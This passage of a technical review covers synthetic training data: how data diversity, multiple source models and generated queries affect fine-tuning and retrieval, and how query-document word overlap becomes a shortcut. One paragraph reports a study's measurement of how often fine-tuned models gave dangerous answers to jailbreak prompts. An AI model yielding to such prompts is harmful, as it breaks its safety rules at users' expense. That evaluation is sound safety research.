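On both tasks, loss tended to fall as diversity rose, but every model trained on generated data did worse than the same model trained on real data. This is unsurprising for the questions, since even the most varied generated set was less diverse than the real one. For the stories, models did worse even when the generated set was more diverse than the real one.

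Zhu and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the generated text differs systematically from real text. The KL divergence from the real data was about 0.01 for the questions. For the stories it was much higher and broadly rose with diversity, from 2.45 in the least diverse set to 3.02 in the most diverse. A longer list of topics evidently makes the stories more varied, partly by adding material that real stories don't cover. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the team never changed the shift while holding diversity constant.

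The abstract draws a stronger conclusion, that moderately diverse data helps when labelled data is scarce and highly diverse data hurts. The main experiment doesn't show this, because there more diversity went with lower loss. The support comes from smaller tests:

- Starting from 2,204 real question-and-answer pairs, adding generated pairs lowered the loss. The less diverse additions helped more, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model, and that model got worse again when generated pairs made up about 80% of the total.
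- When the team repeated the question task at several dataset sizes, the 1-billion-parameter model first improved with diversity and then declined. The smallest model declined throughout.
- Starting from 2,000 real stories, adding generated stories gradually made the models worse, although the added stories made the dataset more diverse at first.

"Moderate" is a position on a seven-level scale devised for the study, so another developer can't use it as a target. A firmer result is that replacing just 10% of the real examples with generated ones, while keeping the dataset the same size, raised the loss on both tasks. Generated data can be useful as an addition to a small real dataset, but in this test it was a poor substitute for real examples the developer already had.

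### One source model or four

Schaffelder and Gatt raised diversity by adding generators. They took a public set of about 15,000 instructions with human answers and made new versions of it. In the single-source version, a Llama 3.1 model answered every instruction. In the multi-source version, four models of similar size from different developers each answered some of the instructions. They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on each version and on the human answers.

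The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token, which is low for predictable text. The table shows how predictable the fine-tuned models' answers were to the original Llama model of the same size, with source models from the same size class.

| Fine-tuned on | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Answers from one model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
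| Answers from four models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on a single source made the models' answers slightly more predictable and narrowed the spread of their perplexities, which the paper calls distribution collapse. Training on four sources made the answers slightly less predictable. Training on human answers had a far larger effect than either. The models trained on four sources also predicted human-written answers better than the single-source models did, and their own wording stayed more varied. The range of meanings in their answers changed less.

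The design can't show that the number of sources caused this. The single source was always a Llama model, so in that condition the 8B model was learning from its own output. Nobody trained a version on only Qwen's answers, for example. That version might also have been less predictable, because other small models' answers had a much higher median perplexity under the original 8B model (2.60) than its own answers did (1.32). Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of source variety from the effects of other differences between the models.

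They also tested resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. A 70B Llama model graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, and answers that scored at least 4 on both counted as dangerous. Across the four versions of the 8B model, 39.4% of answers to the jailbreak prompts were dangerous. The single-source version produced 36.3% of those dangerous answers, compared with the 25% expected from an even split.

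For the 70B model, the effect of adding sources depended on their size. With one source model, dangerous answers became rarer as the source went from small to medium, but with four, they became more common as the sources got larger. A developer therefore can't count on extra source models to make the trained model safer. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about when to refuse, but they didn't test this. Training on human answers also weakened the safeguards, though it lowered the quality of the harmful answers.

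The benefit was more consistent when the fine-tuned models acted as judges of news summaries. The original 8B model preferred Llama's own summaries by 0.258 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Training on one source reduced this to 0.193, four sources to 0.159, and human answers to about zero. The three kinds of training data ranked in the same order for the 70B model.

### Several queries for one document

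Retrieval offers a cleaner test because a developer can keep the documents fixed and change only the queries. Promptagator generated eight queries per document. In *Complexity-Aware Training for OOD Generalization in Dense Retrieval*, Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) asked how much queries for the same document should differ.

They first measured how often the queries for one document repeat each other. A reranker-style model scores every pair of queries for the same document, and the paraphrase ratio is the share of pairs that score above 0.5:

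$$\text{paraphrase ratio} = \frac{\text{query pairs scoring above } 0.5}{\text{all query pairs}}$$

The paper gives a range of 0.51 to 0.78 for three earlier methods that put worked examples in the prompt, but one of them fell to about 0.41 when it generated two or three queries per document. For a page about a planning method called Results-Based Accountability, InPars-style prompts produced three versions of the same question, which was what the method is and how it helps communities.

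Feng and colleagues' own prompt for GPT-4o-mini contains no examples. They request all the queries at once and list the formats to use, such as "why" questions, conditional questions, keywords, claims and comparisons. Each query must target different information. The paraphrase ratio was 0.14 with two queries per document and 0.10 with three.

The paper attributes the paraphrasing to the generator copying the examples. That is probably part of the cause, but the methods also differ in how many queries they request at once. The example-based methods generated each query in a separate request, so the generator had no access to the earlier ones. The diverse prompt gets all the queries in one reply, and the tests of verbalized sampling showed that this by itself reduces repetition.

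In the main comparison, the team trained retrievers on queries for 80,000 MS MARCO documents. On four collections of multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one place, the Contriever retriever averaged an nDCG@10 of 55.2 out of 100 when trained on three diverse queries per document, and 53.3 when trained on three InPars-style queries. On test questions for MS MARCO itself, it scored 53.3 with the diverse queries, 54.4 with the InPars-style queries and 57.5 with human queries.

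Feng and colleagues call this a trade-off between quality and diversity. By quality they mean resemblance to human-written queries, not correctness. A query can match its document well even if it is unlike anything a Bing user would type.

### The controlled comparison

To isolate the effect of diversity, the team wrote two prompts that ask GPT-4o-mini for the same number of queries. One asks for a single question in many wordings, and the other asks for diverse queries. Their paraphrase ratios were roughly 0.5 and 0.04, respectively. Using 8,000 documents, the team trained Contriever on each set of queries. The table shows nDCG@10 on the four multi-hop collections, with one query per document and with five.

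| Collection | One query, paraphrase prompt | One query, diverse prompt | Five queries, paraphrase prompt | Five queries, diverse prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 63.2 |
| HotpotQA | 50.5 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| MuSiQue | 35.9 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| NovelHopQA | 54.3 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 62.1 |

With five queries per document, diversity raised the score by almost 10 points on NovelHopQA, which has questions about passages from novels, and lowered it by 3 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which is based on Wikipedia. The pattern was the same with another retriever, RetroMAE, and with 10 and 20 queries per document. With 20, Contriever's loss on 2WikiMultihopQA grew to 6 points.

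Both prompts produced the same number of queries for the same documents, so this is good evidence that the content of the queries made the difference. Diversity did not improve results on every test, however. On MS MARCO's test questions, the model trained on five diverse queries per document scored 6 points below the one trained on five paraphrases. It scored half a point lower on BEIR, a mixed benchmark of 14 search tasks, and about a point higher on BRIGHT, whose questions require reasoning.

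The columns for one query come from an ablation, which removes part of a method to test whether the rest still works. On NovelHopQA, a single query from the diverse prompt scored 4 points lower than a single query from the paraphrase prompt, and the diverse prompt did better only with several queries. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from varied queries about the same document, and that a wider range of queries across the whole dataset would not be enough.

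The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Going from one to five paraphrases did not raise scores on NovelHopQA, so extra training pairs alone don't explain the improvement. The second half has weaker support. Experiments with fewer than 20 queries used the first ones on the generator's list, and the prompt's list of formats begins with "what" questions, so the single "diverse" query was probably a plain "what" question for most documents. A fairer test would give each document one query in a randomly chosen format.

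An error analysis suggests that training on queries from several angles mainly helps the retriever find the right passage within a book. On NovelHopQA, training on three queries per document instead of one fixed 522 errors and introduced 187 new ones. In 87% of the fixed cases, the one-query retriever had found the right book but the wrong passage, often one that merely mentioned the character named in the question.

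### Does query complexity explain the difference?

Feng and colleagues propose that diversity helps when the test queries are complex. They measure complexity by the number of different content words in a query, which excludes words such as "the" and "what". Queries average 6.3 different content words in 2WikiMultihopQA, 8.6 in both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and 11.6 in NovelHopQA. Across 14 comparisons with two retrievers, the correlation between this number and the benefit of diversity was always about 0.95 or higher, and 12 of the correlations were statistically significant. They call this relationship the Complexity-Diversity Principle and recommend diverse queries for multi-hop tasks with more than ten content words.

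The evidence is thin. Each correlation rests on four points, two of which have nearly the same complexity, and the 14 comparisons aren't independent because they all reuse the same four collections. NovelHopQA also has much longer passages than the other three, averaging over 2,300 characters compared with roughly 300 to 500, and a longer passage has more to ask about.

The team's follow-up tests fit the principle poorly. The next table shows the gain from using five diverse queries instead of five paraphrases when the generator or the retriever changes.

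| Generator and retriever | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | NovelHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Contriever | −3.1 | +4.0 | +0.5 | +9.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RetroMAE | −1.0 | +5.7 | +3.1 | +9.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Embedding | +1.9 | +8.8 | +1.7 | +9.9 |
| Mistral 7B, Contriever | +2.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.7 |

With Qwen3-Embedding as the retriever, the loss on 2WikiMultihopQA becomes a gain. With Mistral as the generator, the simplest queries gain the most and the most complex ones the least, the reverse of what the principle predicts. The paper still presents the Mistral result as support because diversity helped on all four collections. One possible reason for the reversal is that Mistral didn't stick to a single question when asked for paraphrases. Its paraphrases scored 60.9 on NovelHopQA, compared with 52.3 for GPT-4o-mini's.

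The pattern is even less consistent outside multi-hop questions. On ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument with about 82 content words, going from one diverse query to five raised Contriever's score from 44.0 to 55.2. But scores fell on two BRIGHT collections, about psychology and sustainable living, whose queries average more than 45 content words.

A second method from the same paper applies the idea to existing training data. It weights each query by its number of content words, so a query with ten counts twice as much as a query with five. Weighting human-written MS MARCO queries this way raised Contriever's average score on BEIR from 40.4 to 41.4 but lowered its score on MS MARCO's own test questions from 57.5 to 55.9. Qwen3-Embedding gained only 0.2 points on BEIR. In a multilingual test, the average score on other languages rose by 11% after training on Korean and fell by 59%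 after training on French. The French list of words to ignore includes question words, which may have distorted the content-word counts.

Controlled comparisons still show that very different queries for one document can help a great deal on some collections and hurt on others. Content words may be a rough clue to which collections will benefit, but a developer would do better to try both very different and more similar queries on a small sample of real searches.

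### Where more generated queries stop helping

Chitale, Santra and colleagues tested quantity on a much larger scale in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Scalability of LLM-Based Data Augmentation for Retrieval* (2025). They had Llama 3.1 write queries for MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages and added these to about 532,000 human-labelled pairs. In one series of tests, they wrote five queries per passage and varied the share of passages covered (25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). In another, they covered every passage and varied the number of queries for each (one, three, five or seven), which produced up to 62 million training pairs. They trained four small retrievers, in nearly 100 configurations overall.

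The generated queries at first helped the retrievers find more of the relevant documents in their top 100 results on almost every type of task in BEIR. The gains then leveled off, both with more passages and with more queries per passage, even when the prompts asked for several kinds of query. The order of the top ten results improved on some types of task and got slightly worse on others. The decline was largest on fact-checking, perhaps because the standard prompt asked for questions and a fact-checking query is a claim.

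For a fixed budget, Chitale and colleagues recommend covering more documents before writing more queries for each one. With the smaller generator, one query for every passage worked better than five queries for a quarter of them, because queries for the same passage tended to overlap. Feng and colleagues found the same for ordinary search. They compared two sets of 80,000 pairs, one with 80,000 documents and one query each, the other with 8,000 documents and ten diverse queries each. Contriever's BEIR average was 41.4 with the larger set of documents and 39.6 with the smaller one. But on the multi-hop collections, the smaller set raised the average from 52.8 to 53.9, at about a tenth of the generation cost.

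Using a larger generator helped little. Queries from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model led to recall about one point higher than queries from the 8-billion-parameter one, and queries from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did better than both. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* reports a similar result on MTEB, where training examples from the small and large Llama models led to average scores of 66.6 and 66.9, respectively.

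The retriever's earlier training matters more. Chitale and colleagues saw large gains for BERT, a general language model with no search training, much smaller gains for Contriever, which has some, and still smaller gains for E5, which has the most.

A gain on one task is also little guide to gains on others. The embedding study trained 16 models, each on a different combination of data types. Comparing the eight models that saw a given type with the eight that didn't gives that type's average effect, and this is a much stronger design than a correlation. Long queries with short documents raised the clustering average by 1.2 points, but only two of the clustering datasets improved significantly. All 16 models also trained on the same public data, so the effects might differ for a model trained on generated data alone.

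Ordinary training on generated queries can make strong retrievers worse. Tamber and colleagues took three of the best small embedding models of the time and tried to specialise them for particular collections. They had Llama 3.1 8B write six types of query, including questions, claims, titles and keywords, for up to 100,000 passages per collection. With the standard contrastive loss, GTE fell from 75.5 to 71.2 on scientific claims and from 48.7 to 45.1 on financial questions. The other two models also got worse on both. A version of E5 that had never been trained on labelled search data improved from 56.3 to 67.9 on one set of MS MARCO test questions, but it also got worse on scientific claims.

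The same queries became useful when the retriever was trained with listwise distillation. In this method, a large reranker scores 20 passages for each query, and the retriever learns to reproduce the whole pattern of scores instead of treating one passage as right and the rest as wrong. With a small amount of the contrastive loss added, GTE reached 76.3 on scientific claims and 49.5 on financial questions. But on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, it dropped from 92.1 to 82.4. GTE's original training data had included FEVER, while the reranker had been trained only on ordinary search questions.

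## How word overlap between query and document becomes a shortcut

Diversity scores compare queries with one another, so they don't detect whether each query repeats the words of its own source passage. A thousand queries can cover a thousand subjects and still all do this. A model can then do well in training just by matching words, as with the library's question about DVDs. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, and lists word overlap as a typical shortcut in tasks with two texts.

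The generator copies terms from the passage because the passage is in its prompt when it writes the query. A person searching hasn't read the passage, so they describe their problem in whatever words they know.

Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, measured how often generated queries contain terms that a searcher would probably learn only from the results. They used 100 search tasks with short backstories, such as one about a friend worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow outbreak. Crowd workers who saw only the backstories had already written queries for them. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", while a language model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". The team flagged a term if it was prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the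 backstory and from every worker's query.

With a plain prompt, 33.5% of the queries from eight models contained a flagged term. An instruction to avoid unsupported terms reduced this to 20.7%. The models weren't shown any documents, so these terms came from their own knowledge. Adding excerpts from relevant documents to the prompt raised the share of meaningful terms that were flagged from 6.8% to 8.0%, and adding the documents' most distinctive words raised it to 10.2%. The flags are noisy, since human annotators judged that only 45.5% of a sample really required research. But the experiment probably understates copying in training data, because its prompts described a searcher's situation. With a prompt like Promptagator's, the model only has to write a query about the passage.

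### Two ways to count shared words

Take this invented passage about thiamine, also known as vitamin B1:

> Some raw fish contain thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine. Cats fed such fish for weeks can develop a deficiency and lose their balance.

Let $Q$ be the set of content words in the query and $D$ the set in the document, leaving out words such as "the" and "which". Query-word coverage is the share of the query's words that also occur in the document. Jaccard overlap, the score that MinHash estimates for shingles, divides the same count by all the different words in both texts:

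$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|Q \cap D|}{|Q|} \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|Q \cap D|}{|Q \cup D|}$$

The passage has 14 different content words. The table compares a copied query with a more realistic one.

| Query | Content words | Shared | Coverage | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which enzyme in raw fish destroys thiamine? | 5 | 5 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| Why is my kitten wobbly after eating sushi scraps? | 5 | 0 | 0/5 = 0 | 0/19 = 0 |

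The passage answers both questions, but the second shares no content words with it. Neither measure gives any credit for "kitten" and "cats".

Coverage is the better measure of copying, because Jaccard shrinks as the document grows. If the passage were part of a page with 200 different content words, the copied query would still have a coverage of 1, but its Jaccard overlap would drop to 0.025. *DocPC* (2026), which introduces a test set for searching visual documents, reports an average Jaccard of 0.07 between its queries and the keywords of their documents, and takes this as confirmation that the two use largely separate vocabularies. But average coverage was 41.6%, so about two in five query words were among those keywords, and coverage of the full text could only be higher.

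### How training rewards the cue

Suppose a retriever trained with the contrastive loss InfoNCE gives each document a score of 8 times its coverage. This is a modest assumption, because at the temperature of 0.02 that Wang and colleagues used for their embedding model, a gap of 8 in the score is a gap of only 0.16 in cosine similarity.

In a batch of 128 pairs, the copied query has one positive with full overlap and 127 negatives. If the negatives share none of its words, the positive's share of the total is

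$$P = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + 127\,e^0} = \frac{2981}{3108} \approx 0.96$$

The loss is then only 0.04, although the retriever has learned nothing about cats, fish or vitamins. There is also little left to learn from. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, give the gradient, the quantity that determines how training changes the network. For the positive's embedding it is

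$$\nabla_{h_{d^+}} L = -(1-P)\,\frac{h_q}{\tau}$$

Before training, all 128 documents have the same score, so $P$ is 1/128 and the factor $1-P$ is 0.99. Once overlap alone has raised $P$ to 0.96, the factor falls to 0.04.

The same effect appears when the score is a weighted sum of several features. If feature $f$ has the value $f_i$ for document $i$, and $p_i$ is that document's share of the total, the gradient for the feature's weight $w_f$ is

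$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_f} = -\Big(f_{d^+} - \sum_i p_i f_i\Big)$$

The sum includes the positive. Let "meaning" be a feature that is 1 for a document that answers the question and 0 for all others. The table shows the size of each feature's gradient while the meaning feature's weight is still zero.

| Situation | $P$ | Gradient for overlap | Gradient for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
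| Overlap learned, 127 negatives without shared words | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus one negative with the same words | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Training initially favours both features equally, so the network first learns whichever is easier to use. Once that feature has reduced the loss, little gradient remains for learning the other.

Adding a negative such as "Cooking raw fish destroys the enzyme that breaks down thiamine", which contains all five of the query's content words but doesn't name the enzyme, lowers the positive's share to 0.49. Giving overlap more weight raises both scores together, so it can't bring the loss below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Only a feature that distinguishes the two passages can, and the gradient for meaning is now about 24 times the gradient for overlap.

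Real batches are less clear-cut, because unrelated documents also share some words with a query. If each of the 127 negatives contained a fifth of the query's words, $P$ would be 0.83 and the gradient would shrink less. Real retrievers also start from a pretrained language model that already represents some meaning.

Robinson and colleagues showed that a low loss doesn't rule out a shortcut. They proved that, under idealised assumptions including unlimited negatives, a network can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring any one of several useful features. They also trained 33 networks on images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss recognised colour better but shape and texture worse. Harder negatives improved recognition of shape and texture but worsened recognition of colour.

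That last result suggests a similar risk for retrieval, but only by analogy, because the experiments used images. If every negative repeated the query's words, the retriever might learn to ignore matching words altogether, which would harm searches for a product code or a medicine.

Text retrievers learn to use word overlap even when they are trained on questions written by people. *What Are You Token About?* (2022) translated the embeddings of DPR, an early neural retriever, into ranked lists of words. Of the words that a question shared with its passage, 16% were in the top 20 for the question's embedding before training, and 63% were after training. For the passage's embedding, the share rose from 8% to 53%. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) lists a preference for literal matches among the biases that can make a retriever rank other text above the passage that contains the answer.

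### An early test in question answering

The best-known evidence that generated questions can strengthen this bias comes from *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021), which studied models that read a passage and pick out the answer to a question. The study used SQuAD, a dataset whose questions people wrote with the passage in front of them, so many already reuse its words. Four question generators, none of them a large language model, copied even more from the passage than the human writers did.

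Shinoda and colleagues counted every word when measuring coverage, even "in" and "which". By that count, the copied query about fish has a coverage of 5/7, or 0.71. Shinoda's team called questions with a coverage of 0.3 or less "hard" and the rest "easy". They then trained two sizes of BERT on the human questions, with and without generated ones.

For comparison, they also made 70,000 low-overlap questions by swapping the words that the human questions shared with the passage for synonyms from a dictionary database. "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?" The table shows how each addition changed the smaller model's share of exactly correct answers, in percentage points.

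| Added questions | Development set, low overlap | Development set, high overlap | Test set, low overlap | Test set, high overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestingQG | −2.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| SemanticQG | −1.9 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| InfoHCVAE | −0.3 | +1.1 | +2.6 | +0.3 |
| VQAG | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Synonym replacement | +1.2 | −0.4 | +2.7 | −0.1 |

The paper concludes that generated questions often hurt performance on low-overlap questions while helping on high-overlap ones. For the smaller BERT, the development results fit this well, but on the test set three of the four generators improved both scores. For the larger BERT, all four generators lowered the high-overlap scores on both sets. Across both models and both sets, generated questions lowered the low-overlap score in only 9 of 16 comparisons. The low-overlap groups are also small. Judging by the overall scores,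 they have about 500 development questions and 800 test questions, so a one-point change represents five to eight answers.

Replacing words with synonyms gave more consistent results. It produced the highest share of exact answers on low-overlap questions in all four combinations of model and set, with gains of 0.5 to 2.7 points, but it also lowered the high-overlap score every time, by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The method needs human-written questions to start from, and a synonym can change a question's meaning, as when "documents" became "text file".

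Factors other than word overlap also affected how much the generated questions harmed the smaller model. HarvestingQG and SemanticQG generated questions for the same passages and answers, with a similar spread of overlap, but HarvestingQG's questions harmed the model more.

### Do generated queries overlap more than human ones?

Papers on generated search data often assume that generated queries reuse words from their source documents. *Expand, Highlight, Generate* (Askari, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) names this overlap as the first limitation of earlier work and uses it to argue for generating documents from real queries instead. The introduction gives no figure or citation for the claim, so it is a motivation for the method rather than a finding.

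Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) measured word overlap between queries and documents in *OBLIQ-IR*. Their retriever is for queries that describe a hidden property of a document, such as its author's style or a half-remembered exchange in a congressional hearing. They had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model write training queries and told it to avoid the document's distinctive words. The table compares the coverage of these queries with that of the benchmark's official queries.

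| Task | Generated queries | Official queries |
|---|---|---|
| Stance of a tweet | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Method of a maths problem | 9.7% | 8.1% |
| Writing style | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| Congressional hearings | 35.9% | 10.2% |

On the hearings task, the generated queries shared over three times as much of their vocabulary with the document as the official queries did, even though the prompt prohibited shared words. Jaccard overlap shows a much smaller difference, 0.043 for the generated queries against 0.030 for the official ones. On two other tasks, the generated queries had nearly the same overlap as the official ones. However, the official hearings queries had been specially designed to limit shared words. The comparison therefore measures how well a generator follows an instruction to avoid overlap, and provides little evidence about how queries from an ordinary prompt compare with those from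 ordinary searchers.

Abdalla and colleagues argue that their retriever didn't simply learn the shortcut, because its nDCG@10 on the official hearing queries was 0.281, compared with 0.183 for the best published system. But that score includes reranking by the same 27-billion-parameter model. The retriever alone scored 0.187, so most of the lead comes from the reranker. The team also trained with hard negatives chosen by BM25, which discourage reliance on word overlap.

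Kucia and Gawlik's *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. The paper tests the chatbot's search component on 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook wrote from the faculty's pages, and on 165 student survey questions that could be answered from a known page. Adding BM25 keyword matching to an embedding search raised the share of generated questions with the right page in the top five results from 84.9% to 89.6%. For the students' questions, the share fell from 54.5% to 52.7%, a difference of three questions.

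Word matching therefore helped only with the generated questions, as one would expect if they reused more of the pages' wording. But the generated questions were also much longer, averaging 15.7 words against 6.8, and a longer question gives BM25 more words to match even if the coverage is the same.

Generated queries are often longer than real ones. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 real queries from a Danish search system with generated ones. The real queries averaged 7.0 words and only 21% were well-formed sentences, while GPT-5.2's averaged 21.5 words. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also found that real queries were shorter in a set of Bing-style queries. For searches of scientific papers, *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) reports that purely generated queries contained more constraints and more formal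 wording than human ones. None of these results measures word overlap, and length alone is easy to fix, since the Danish project's keyword queries, rewritten by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged 6.5 words.

Generated queries also tend to be easier. *Generative Benchmarking* (Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, 2025), a report from the search-database company Chroma, compared generated queries with real questions to the support bot of Weights & Biases, a platform for AI developers. Retrieval scores were higher for queries generated with a plain prompt than for the real ones. Adding context and sample queries to the prompt narrowed the gap, but one embedding model still found the right document in its top ten results for 53.0% of the generated queries, compared with 43.9% of the real ones. This could be because the generated queries copied words from the documents or because they were more specific.

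The claim is plausible, and the indirect evidence supports it. But the only direct comparison among these studies uses an unusual benchmark and a generator instructed not to copy.

### Generated queries that train retrievers well

If copying words from the document into the query seriously harmed training, retrievers trained on generated queries should do clearly worse than those trained on human queries. Tamber and colleagues compared the two on MS MARCO passages, using the version of E5 that had not been trained on labelled search data. The generated queries again came from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows nDCG@10 (0 to 100) on two years of a public evaluation.

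| Training queries | Number | 2019 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| Human | 56,000 | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Generated, with sample queries in the prompt | 56,000 | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| Generated, without samples | 56,000 | 70.8 | 70.5 |
| Generated, with samples | 96,000 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Generated, without samples | 98,000 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

When the training sets were the same size, generated queries worked about as well as human queries on the 2019 test and were three points worse on the 2020 test. Larger sets of generated queries did better than the human queries on the 2019 test but were still slightly behind on the 2020 test. This is strong evidence that generated queries can be useful training data.

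This is weaker evidence that overlap does no harm, because listwise distillation offers some protection. The retriever imitates a reranker, which would give a low score to a passage that, like the added negative in the calculation above, repeated the query's words without answering it. The same reranker also rejected more of the human queries than of the generated ones in the filtering step.

Memorisation may have helped as well. When Hong and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for queries about passages from public test sets, it sometimes returned the original human query word for word. On English Wikipedia passages, about 12% of the generated queries had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the original. MS MARCO wasn't among the nine sets they tried, but it is public and widely used, so Llama could have been trained on its queries too.

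Standard benchmarks can also hide the shortcut. *BEIR* (2021), which introduced the search benchmark of that name, notes that many of its datasets used BM25 or a similar method to choose which documents people would judge. The scoring treats every unjudged document as irrelevant, including good answers that use different words from the query. When the researchers judged 980 missing query-document pairs in a COVID-19 dataset, the score of ANCE, a retriever that compares embeddings, rose from 0.654 to 0.735. Methods that match words improved only slightly.

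However, overlap is often a good signal. A vet might search for "thiaminase raw fish cats", and every word is in the passage. *A Thorough Examination on Zero-shot Dense Retrieval* (2022) calculated coverage for six test sets. BM25 generally did better where coverage was high, and embedding retrievers did better where it was low.

A retriever can also fail by ignoring exact words. *Are We There Yet?* (2022) counts it as a serious failure if the top passage shares at most one word piece with the query. Ordinary training on relevance data reduced the share of queries with no match at all to 0.33%. *RaDeR* (2025) trains a retriever for mathematical theorems on a deliberate mix of low-overlap and term-matching queries. A sensible target for training data is therefore the amount of overlap in real searches, which will be high for some collections.

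### Testing a dataset and a retriever

BM25 gives a cheap test of the training data, because it uses only words. For each query, it scores the positive document and a negative one:

$$\text{BM25 win rate} = \frac{\text{cases where BM25 scores the positive higher}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Ties count as half. A rate of 50% means word overlap doesn't help, and a rate near 100% means a retriever could learn almost everything it needs from overlap alone. Suppose the negative is a passage on how to store raw fish. For the copied query, BM25 finds five matching words in the positive and two in the negative, so it picks the right passage. For the question about the wobbly kitten, it finds no matching words in either passage, so they tie.

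BM25's win rate depends on how the negatives were chosen. With random documents it will be close to 100% for almost any dataset, including human-written ones, because most random documents are about something else. If the negatives came from BM25's own top results, the rate will be low because they were selected for their high BM25 scores. A developer should therefore compare the rates for generated and real queries, choosing negatives the same way for both. If the rate is 97% for generated queries and 78% for real ones, the training data is much easier to solve by word matching than the actual task.

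A high win rate shows that the retriever could use the shortcut, but not that it does. To check, the developer can group real queries by coverage and test the retriever on each group before and after training. Low-overlap queries are usually harder for any model, so the change in score matters more than the score itself. If nDCG@10 rises from 60 to 66 on high-overlap queries but falls from 35 to 30 on low-overlap ones, the retriever probably relies more on shared words than it did before training. The average score could still rise if most test queries have high overlap, as in SQuAD.

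A developer without search logs can collect a small test set using the method that produced the human queries in Ma and colleagues' study. The library's staff could describe a situation, such as returning a film a week late, and ask people what they would type. These people should not see the help pages first, because they will then copy the wording, as a language model does.

Another check needs no relevance labels. *RATIO* (2026), a benchmark for finding related ideas in scientific papers, measured the Jaccard overlap between each query and the retriever's top results before and after fine-tuning. The overlap fell in all 24 comparisons, so the fine-tuned retriever relied less on shared words. A rise would be a warning sign, but a fall alone doesn't show that retrieval improved, since a retriever that returned random sentences would also reduce the overlap.

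## Generating queries that share fewer words with their documents

A prompt that bans the document's own words will usually reduce the overlap. Keeping the query relevant is harder. Here are five queries that a language model might write for the passage about raw fish and thiamine:

| Query | Coverage | Does the passage answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which enzyme in raw fish destroys thiamine? | 5/5 | Yes |
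| Is uncooked fish dangerous for cats? | 2/4 | Yes |
| Why is my kitten wobbly after eating sushi scraps? | 0/5 | Yes |
| Why is my pet unwell? | 0/2 | Hardly, and thousands of other pages would do as well |
| Why does my kitten itch after eating prawns? | 0/4 | No |

The last three queries all have a coverage of zero, but only the one about sushi would make a good training example. A developer can use coverage to check whether the copying has stopped, but not whether the passage still answers the query.

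Researchers have tried to reduce word overlap by changing the prompt's input text, its instructions, or the finished query. Some have instead generated documents for existing queries.

### Masking, paraphrasing and shortening

In *IR2*, the 2024 paper that found GPT-4's queries mirroring their documents, Wang and colleagues tested three changes to the Promptagator recipe:

- **Masking:** GPT-3.5 picks out the document's key phrases, and a script hides a random 40%, 60% or 80% of them. GPT-4 writes a query from what is left, usually with one sample query as a guide to style.
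- **Paraphrasing:** GPT-4 splits the document into aspects, rewords each one and combines them into a query. GPT-3.5 could not follow this prompt.
- **Shortening:** GPT-3.5 condenses a finished query into a simpler one with fewer details.

The team trained four embedding models on each kind of query, with and without shortening, and averaged 20 runs for each. The table shows recall@5, the percentage of relevant documents in the top five results, for E5-Large-v2. In WhatsThatBook, people describe a book whose title they have forgotten, and the retriever has to find the book's description. In ArguAna, it has to find the counter-argument to an argument.

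| Training queries | WhatsThatBook | WhatsThatBook, shortened | ArguAna | ArguAna, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptagator | 41.53 | – | 69.41 | – |
| 40% masked | 41.40 | 45.50 | 78.72 | 77.76 |
| 60% masked | 44.15 | 46.23 | 78.16 | 78.34 |
| 80% masked | 28.30 | 44.80 | 77.37 | 78.44 |
| Paraphrased | 42.15 | 44.90 | 72.06 | 71.59 |

On WhatsThatBook, 60% masking followed by shortening worked best, beating Promptagator by 4.7 points. Masking 80% without shortening lowered the score by 13 points. On ArguAna, 80% masking still beat Promptagator by 8 points.

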